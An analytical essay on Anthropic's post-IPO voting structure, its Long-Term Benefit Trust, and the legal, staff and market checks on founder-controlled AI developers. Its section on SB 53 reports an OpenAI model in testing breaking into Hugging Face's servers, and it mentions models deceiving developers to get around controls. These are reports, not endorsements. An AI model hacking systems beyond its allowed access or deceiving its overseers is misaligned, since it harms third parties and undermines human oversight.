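| A | The public, the founders personally and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, at one vote a share | Nothing; it is the ordinary stock |
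| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No end date reported |
| F | The Founder LLC, which has one share | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | Fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
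| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | The election and removal of four directors | No expiry date |

Amazon and Google have the most commercial power of Anthropic's investors, but their Class N shares give them no say in general shareholder votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%. Both can still pressure Anthropic through the contracts under which they supply it with computing and money.

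Class E is the most unusual part of the design. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned it to provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a vote on specified protections. Employees therefore have no formal say over ordinary business, but they may decide whether the trust survives.

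### One share with half the votes

Popular AI lists the Founder LLC's seven members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. An ordinary supervoting share carries a fixed number of votes, so its weight falls as the company issues more stock. The Class F share carries a fixed fraction of the votes instead. If there are *n* Class A votes, it has

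**(0.501 / 0.499) × n ≈ 1.004n**

If 12 billion Class A shares were outstanding, which is about the maximum today, the Class F share would carry slightly more than 12 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes.

A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three of the other six to agree with him. Even if his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, sided with him, they would need two more. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders would in effect decide the outcome.

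The number needed for a majority falls as founders leave. With three members left, two people could cast 50.1% of the votes.

The founders' own stake is much smaller. It was about 10% before the listing, by Lichtenberg's share counts, and the new stock reduced it. Anthropic (2026) sold or arranged the sale of 1,127 million shares in the offering, and Anthropic (2026) lists about 24 million of those as coming from existing holders. Zinner adds a private sale of $26 billion of stock. If those buyers also paid the $83 offer price:

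- Founders' shares: 7 × 240 million = 1,680 million
- Shares before the offering: about 16,940 million, since 846.8 million were about 5% of the company
- New shares sold to the public: 1,127 million − 24 million = 1,103 million
- New shares in the private sale: $26 billion / $83 = about 313 million
- Founders' combined equity after the listing: 1,680 / 18,350 = 9.2%

The founders also vote their Class A shares, roughly 14% of the class, which adds about seven percentage points to the Founder LLC's 50.1%. If all seven founders agree, they cast about 57% of general votes. The Class A portion will shrink as they give shares away, though they may still vote some of the shares they donate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

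### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust elects four directors and can remove them, but Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust can therefore block important decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can, only through the directors it elects.

Trustees also advise the company's leaders and get advance notice of some actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter that applied before the listing required notice to the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an earlier charter gave the trust five days' notice of a transfer of half the votes. Five days is enough time to object, but not much time to find and appoint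 new directors.

The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. A majority of the existing trustees chooses each new one after notifying the board's nominating committee. The committee can't veto the choice, but Daniela Amodei, a senior manager who sits on it, learns of a prospective trustee before the appointment is final. Nasdaq would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. The founders also helped to choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker.

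Four of the five places were filled at the listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve
- Chris Stubbs, a physicist

The prospectus says the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects, but none of the four trustees has made a career in it. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. The trustees are well equipped to recognise a dishonest executive or a conflict of interest. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers,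 or hire outside ones, to judge whether a model's test results are frightening.

A trustee who might later want a well-paid job at Anthropic is not entirely disinterested, even without owning any shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee.

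The trust has also been slow to use its main power. In February 2026 it gained the right to elect four directors. Its fourth, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April, but another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to loops, the trust had still not replaced Kreps in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. So for most of 2026 the trust was entitled to a board majority but didn't have one, and under the charter at that time Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken a tie.

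### Who can end the trust's power

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could reportedly amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust described this arrangement in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) and called it "a kind of failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* highlighted this passage and noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. If a few large investors could assemble the supermajority, the trustees would keep their power only as long as they never used it in a way those investors strongly opposed.

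The charter contained a separate and much harder route, which was to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways to reach the required majority. The first needed approval from the founders, half of the earliest preferred stock and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. The second needed 85% of all general votes. The trust also had to consent, so nobody could use this route against it. loops concluded that any real power to dismantle the trust must lie in the trust agreement.

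With the new shares, public shareholders have at most 49.9% of general votes, so they cannot overrule anyone while the founders agree among themselves. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the Founder LLC cannot do so alone because it needs the employees' Class E votes.

| Who wants to overrule the trust | Before the listing | Since the listing |
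|---|---|---|
| Outside investors without the founders | Reportedly yes, with a large enough supermajority | No |
| Founders alone | No | No, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Founders and employees together | Only as part of a wider supermajority | Yes, on Mowshowitz's reading |

If the founders had no special power of this kind, the trust could block any attempt to remove it. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of stock also generally gets its own vote on a change that would damage its rights.

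In 2023, OpenAI's popular chief executive and most of its staff forced out the company's directors by threatening to leave. The override gives Anthropic's founders and staff the legal power to do something similar by vote, without anyone resigning.

How well the employees' vote protects the trust depends partly on the majority required. About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, enough to meet almost any threshold. It also depends on who the employees are. Many Anthropic employees joined because they were worried about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders remove a trust that was blocking a dangerous release. But most own stock, and executives decide whom to hire. If the trust and the founders quarrelled for a year, the staff who agreed with the trust might be the first to leave.

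The founders can therefore remove their guardians if they have their staff's support, but investors cannot. Compared with OpenAI's old board, this trust is less likely to do too much, which is Fried and Reiter's fear about guardians, and more likely to do too little.

### Following one decision

Suppose tests show that a new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could help someone shut down a power grid. Suppose also that selling this version would add $100 billion to the company's value.

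Anthropic's executives decide first whether to release a model. Until February 2026, the company's published safety policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", a post that co-founder Jared Kaplan held. They had to tell the board and the trust their decision before releasing the model. The prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board.

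The executives are in a strong position if they want to withhold the model. The seven founders would together give up about $9 billion, and other shareholders about $91 billion. Those other shareholders could not vote the founders out or elect any director without the founders' support. The trustees would lose no money, and the directors they choose may legally put the public purpose ahead of some profit. This arrangement removes most of the danger of amoral drift among scattered shareholders.

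Funders could still make the decision costly. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic might also lose a loan or an investment if a model earns nothing. The listing made this threat less urgent. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, while about $71 billion of its spending commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. The share sales alone could cover those bills. But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, so it could not go long without growing revenue.

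If the executives wanted to release the model and the trustees thought they were wrong, the trustees would first have to find out about the plan. The notice rule that loops describes covers the transfer of a capable model, and it is not clear that selling access to customers counts as a transfer. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, so the trustees would probably hear about a serious dispute, but only if someone told the committee.

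The four directors chosen by the trust could then outvote the other three and order the executives to wait, if all four seats were filled and all four agreed. If the directors sided with the executives, the trustees could replace them. Three trustees would be enough if the trust decides by simple majority, as it does when it appoints new trustees. New directors could stop the sale or dismiss Dario Amodei. A late order to withdraw Claude would still do some good because, unlike a model with public weights, Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents.

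The founders' three directors could not block that order. They could only ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. It is unclear how quickly they could overrule it, or whether the directors already in office would stay. Those details might decide the outcome, because a delay of a few months could give someone time to fix the danger or the public time to learn about it.

If the trustees did nothing, it is unclear who could make them act. According to the lawyers' account, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Members of the public cannot enforce it, and neither can any official with a role like the one the attorneys general have at OpenAI.

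Anthropic's structure is therefore much better at protecting cautious executives from investors than at restraining those who are not cautious enough. This design is reasonable if the founders are the most careful people involved. Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether they are, although all the decisions below came before the Founder LLC received its share.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

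In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools.

Some critics suspected that the claimed danger was mainly publicity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So the danger was probably real, even if the announcement also helped Anthropic's reputation.

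On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had kept its best product from most customers for about two months, until it could sell a version it considered safe enough.

This is the best example of Anthropic limiting a valuable model because of the harm it could do. The cost is hard to estimate, since some large organisations had access throughout and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Limiting a model for two months is also much easier than giving up a product permanently. There is no public sign that investors objected, so the decision is better evidence of the executives' caution than of whether they needed protection from shareholders.

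### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive, and investors did complain. In July 2025 Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The company allowed the military to use Claude for most purposes but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

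Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. He acted under two laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

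The contract was small, but the label could have driven away every customer that also worked for the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the label might reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging the company to calm the dispute. Some of them mainly disliked how Amodei had handled the argument, and not all wanted Anthropic to give up its limits.

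Most of the feared losses did not happen. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude to customers outside the military. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and put in new money at $965 billion in May. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Amodei could not have known in February that it would turn out this way, so the refusal is good evidence that he was willing to risk a lot of money to keep a promise. It is weaker evidence for giving founders a majority of the votes, because Anthropic held its position without its founders having one. Investors who wanted a quieter approach could only ask for it, and any who sold over the refusal would have missed a large gain.

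People who want powerful AI under public control also disagree about the case. Those who object to founders making public policy might think that an elected government, not Amodei, should decide what the military does with AI. Others worry more about a small group using AI to seize a state, and they would see a company's refusal to supply surveillance tools as a necessary check. Both groups can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether existing law restrained the Pentagon enough.

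### The end of the promise to pause

In the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic dropped the best-known part of its safety policy. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or release a model above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, and to pause if they were late, whatever its competitors did.

The version published on 24 February removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for reducing them. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This provision would not apply if Anthropic believed it was behind a competitor.

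Explaining the reasoning to Time, Kaplan said that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were moving ahead quickly. A pause by a careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to study the strongest models and influence the rules. Anthropic also thought the old policy had required guarantees that nobody yet knew how to give, because the science of testing models had developed more slowly than the models.

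This argument is valid but incomplete. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, pausing delays the danger by only a month. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to pause regardless of competitors is only useful when competitors have not paused. The company had presented the policy as a way to bind itself in advance, then dropped the commitment when it began to look like a disadvantage.

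The founders themselves argued for this change, and neither investors nor the Founder LLC's votes explain it. Under the policy's rules, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, which had chosen three of the six directors then in office. There is no public sign that the trustees or those three directors objected. They may have agreed with Kaplan or asked for improvements in private, but the trust did not preserve the company's strongest safety commitment.

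Before the listing, Anthropic's critics used the decision as their main evidence against the company. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of the promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

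The charge about self-improvement has some support in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and is warning that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic can answer that admitting the danger is better than hiding it, and that a cautious company should reach such a technology first. Critics reply that every developer can justify itself the same way, and that each one that does gives the others another reason to hurry.

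The signatures are weaker evidence of what Anthropic should do instead, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Some presumably wanted Anthropic to stop, while others may have objected mainly to a company claiming to be safer than it is. They could agree that Anthropic's words and actions did not match but disagree about which should change.

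The founders can now also use the Founder LLC's single share to protect the February decision from shareholder votes. Even if every public shareholder voted to ask Anthropic to restore the promise to pause, the founders could defeat the proposal. Directors chosen by the trust could still restore the promise against the founders' wishes, unless the founders persuaded the employees to help overrule the trust.

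## Who can overrule a founder who holds the votes

No shareholder can outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX, and the directors of both companies serve with the founder's consent. Anyone who wants to stop either man needs another means, such as a lawsuit, a statute, a mass resignation, a supply contract or a government order. Most of these work slowly, and few can prevent a model release.

### What a controlling shareholder owes

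A controlling shareholder's fiduciary duty is mainly a rule against self-dealing. When a company does business with its controller, a court asks whether the deal is in the company's interests or whether the controller is gaining at the expense of minority shareholders (Porter, *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling-Stockholder Transactions*).

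Suppose a founder who owns 13% of a company sells it a startup worth $4 billion for $10 billion. He gains $6 billion on the sale and loses $780 million through his stake, so he ends up about $5.2 billion ahead at the other shareholders' expense. A court can cancel such a deal or make him repay the money.

If the same founder orders the release of a badly tested model, he takes nothing from the other shareholders, who profit with him if it goes well. Delaware judges normally leave such decisions to the directors, as long as the directors acted in good faith and informed themselves first.

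Delaware narrowed its courts' review of self-dealing in March 2025 with a law called SB 21. Previously, a controlling shareholder's deal escaped close review only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* that a controlling shareholder who meets the conditions is protected from both damages and court orders undoing the deal. SB 21 also protects controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness alone.

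Delaware's supreme court upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026. Shareholders can still bring claims for breach of duty, but they can win less, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* (2026). SB 21 also makes it harder for them to gather evidence by limiting their demands for company records, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026). In general, they can now get formal documents such as board minutes, but not emails. The staff messages about Zuckerberg and chatbots became public through New Mexico's lawsuit, and a Meta shareholder would probably not have obtained them.

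SB 21 probably changed little for AI safety, because shareholder suits had never done much to advance it. The court that dismissed McRitchie's case against Zuckerberg held that directors owe their duty to investors in their own company. SpaceX investors face further obstacles under Texas law and the company's bylaws.

Delaware law imposes one duty to investors that bears on safety, which is that directors must make a genuine effort to oversee whether the company obeys the law. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for having no system to keep themselves informed about food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar case about the 737 Max for $237.5 million in 2021. Both suits came after people had died, and the Boeing settlement went to the company, not to the victims' families.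 The duty could matter more as legislatures pass AI laws, because directors are not allowed to knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable.

Directors of a public benefit corporation appear to have a broader duty, but outsiders can't easily enforce it. In Delaware, the directors owe no duty to the people the company is meant to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced profit against the public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case.

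Winning one would be much harder. The directors need only show that they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. An executive can nearly always offer a sensible reason for releasing a model, such as keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. This would at least make someone responsible for asking questions, but at a company like Meta, the founder would still choose the committee's members.

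### What the AI statutes require

AI statutes are the most direct limit on a controlling founder because they apply to a developer no matter who owns it. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

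Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It must also send officials a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

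| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
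| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official stop a release? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

The state laws turn some safety commitments into legal obligations. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty under SB 53, but only the attorney general can seek it. However, the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later. The RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) requires only that the developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A founder who dislikes a promise can therefore have it removed before it constrains the company, much as Meta dropped its explicit promise to stop developing a critical model.

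The penalties are also tiny for companies of this size. Meta takes in $3 million in about six minutes, and Zuckerberg's share of a $3 million penalty would be about $390,000. A 3% fine under the EU law would cost Meta nearly $8 billion at its latest quarterly revenue rate, and Zuckerberg's share would be about $1 billion.

New York came close to giving officials grounds to block a release. The frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. A large developer must still file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, but this requirement gives officials no power to judge the model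 itself. A developer that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees.

The disclosure statement may omit the founders whose control matters most. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. Musk has 82.3% of SpaceX's votes but less than half of its equity, and Zuckerberg has roughly 13% of Meta's equity. Unless the regulator counts votes as well as equity, neither man would appear. The regulator could fix this, since it has broad power to write rules.

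Neither state law makes anyone inside the company personally answerable for a model's safety. New York requires a developer to name three contacts for officials' questions, but they need not have any authority over releases. By contrast, American law has since 2002 required the chief executive of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, and knowingly certifying false ones can lead to prison. A founder who overrules his safety staff does not have to sign a comparable statement about a model's safety.

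Only the EU law gives a regulator real power to stop a release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. The European Commission can demand information, test a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law binds both companies. It requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who deals with regulators but does not decide what the company releases. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training the model or using it in the United States.

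The state laws may not last either. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley.

### The hack that SB 53 missed

An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of California's SB 53, and the law did not cover it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI was still testing the model when it attacked (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). Rules about what a developer must publish on release would therefore have applied too late.

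The training threshold is part of the problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in Chinese. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic now wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals', which makes the proposal more credible than most companies' requests for regulation.

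A lower threshold might not be enough, because New York's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If a model broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the break-in would not count unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

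In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The state already has to review its definition of a frontier model every year, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit was quick for its kind but still came four months after the break-in.

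### Staff who object

Staff can act earlier than any regulator, because they see the test results first and the company needs them to train and release a model. They have the most power when many of them threaten to leave at once for a rival that wants them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in five days, though that decision was to fire the chief executive. Google's staff won a pledge against AI weapons in 2018, and it lasted almost seven years. Staff who leave one at a time have much less effect, and each departure removes someone who might have objected to the next release.

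Publicity can also help. In May 2024 Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. This was an easier concession than withholding a model, but it let former staff speak more freely.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

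SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. It does not cover reports to METR, the outside evaluator Korbak was talking to before OpenAI dismissed him. Devin Kim left xAI in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so his suit presumably relies on older laws. New York removed the whistleblower section from its RAISE Act in March.

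In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

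OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical of the staff. But they include people with direct knowledge of the models, and neither company dismissed the concern.

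One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. As Anthropic's spokesperson said, that does not make a model safe. It would also weaken several outside checks, because the developer would have no release to report on, the European Commission could not withdraw the model, and customers could not reject it. State officials would still get summaries of internal risks, but both states exempt these from public-records requests. For anyone worried about a founder having sole access to the most capable AI, keeping a model internal could be worse than releasing it.

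Automation may also reduce what staff can threaten. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work without the staff, and a fraction *r* of the staff walk out, the company loses

**r(1 − f)**

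of its output. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter. If 90% of a company's staff walked out, it would lose 89% of its output when AI does 1% of the work, 67% when AI does 26%, and 18% when AI does 80%.

For now, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The few people able to supervise it might become harder to replace, which would give them more power than an ordinary researcher has today. But a founder would then need to keep only those few people loyal.

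### Suppliers, customers and governments

A cloud company could stop a developer's work within hours by cutting off the developer's access to computing. No cloud company is publicly known to have done this because a frontier model was unsafe. Cloud companies sell computing, so they usually have reason to want development to continue.

This check is also weakest at the companies where founders have the most power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, whereas Meta, Google and xAI have their own large data centres. These three still need suppliers, especially for chips, but no single cloud company could shut any of them down.

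Large customers could require safety tests in their contracts and refuse to buy a model that failed. A bank or hospital that did this might get an answer sooner than a regulator would. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves, and some want fewer limits. The Pentagon, the most powerful buyer to pressure a frontier developer so far, wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions.

Governments have had more success with products already in use. xAI restricted Grok's sexualised images, though incompletely, soon after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Bonta also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that January, according to The Criterion AI, a blog relaying a Reuters interview. So many governments acted at once that it is impossible to tell which one changed Musk's mind.

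A court order is more reliable but takes much longer. New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots came two years and eight months after the state sued, and it applies only in that state. Even so, it is probably the clearest case of an outsider forcing a founder-controlled developer to change a safety rule, because Meta must obey it even if Zuckerberg disagrees.

Officials get better terms when a developer needs their permission, as OpenAI did when it restructured in 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release comes from a memorandum that California's attorney general obtained then. Meta and SpaceX have no nonprofit parent, so they have never needed this kind of approval.

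### Before a release or after harm

The table ranks the checks by how early they can act.

| Check | When it can act | How fast | Record on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who refuse to work | Before a release | Days | Won Google's weapons pledge in 2018, which Google dropped in 2025 |
| Computing suppliers | Before a release | Hours, in principle | No known case |
| Large customers | Before they buy | Weeks or months | The Pentagon pushed for fewer limits |
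| European Commission | Possibly before a release, more likely soon after | Unclear | Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |
| Governments that block a product | After harm appears | Days | xAI restricted Grok's images in January 2026 |
| State attorneys general | After harm | Months to sue, years to win | New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots |
| Shareholder suits | After investors lose money | Years | No known success |

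The people best placed to act before a release mostly have a financial reason not to. Staff own shares, suppliers sell computing and customers want the product. State attorneys general have no such stake, but under current law they usually have to wait until a model has hurt someone. Only the European Commission is both independent of the developer's profits and legally able to keep a model off the market, so its first contested case will do much to show whether anyone can overrule a founder with a majority of the votes.

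## What happens to founder control over time

Supervoting shares can outlast the reasons for granting them, including trust in the founder. Zuckerberg is 42 and could control Meta for another 40 years. In that time a founder may tire of the work, give away most of his shares, change his politics or fall ill, and someone who had no part in founding the company may inherit the votes.

### How long founders stay in charge

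Adams and Ferreira looked for evidence that unequal votes keep chief executives in their jobs. They began with 4,969 American listings from 2000 to 2025 and removed shell companies, investment funds and some others, which left 3,290. They estimated that, in the first ten years after a listing, the chief executive would spend 6.5 years in the post at companies with equal votes and 6.2 years at dual-class companies. Founder chief executives lasted about seven weeks longer at dual-class companies, a difference well within the margin of error. The method could detect larger effects, since it showed that founders outlasted hired chief executives by about a year.

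Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, compared 79 dual-class companies with similar equal-vote ones and found that the median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Acquisitions explained the whole difference, since buyers acquired 32% of the equal-vote companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones, and chief executives left for other reasons at nearly the same rate in both groups.

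These averages offer little reassurance about Zuckerberg, who has run Meta for the 14 years since its listing. Adams and Ferreira found only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing, and only eight after 15 years. They suggest that a few extreme cases have shaped the common belief that these founders never leave. Zuckerberg is one of those extreme cases, which matters for AI safety because he controls a frontier developer.

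The studies also track who is chief executive, which can differ from who has the votes. Eric Schmidt, a hired manager, was Google's chief executive when it listed in 2004 and left the post in 2011. By this measure Google had an ordinary change of leadership, but Page and Brin kept their ten-vote shares and together now hold a majority of the votes.

### Whether investors gain or lose

In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts 37 dual-class companies among 90 listings in 2025, a higher fraction than Adams and Ferreira found. He includes any company with two or more classes of shares, whereas Adams and Ferreira leave out companies whose earlier owners keep their stakes in a partnership beneath the listed company, usually for tax reasons, and vote through a second class of stock. Both counts exclude very low-priced shares, so the different treatment of these partnerships probably explains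 most of the gap.

Ritter also measured what investors earned over the three years after the first day of trading. The last column compares each listing with an older company of similar size and valuation.

| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, equal votes | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
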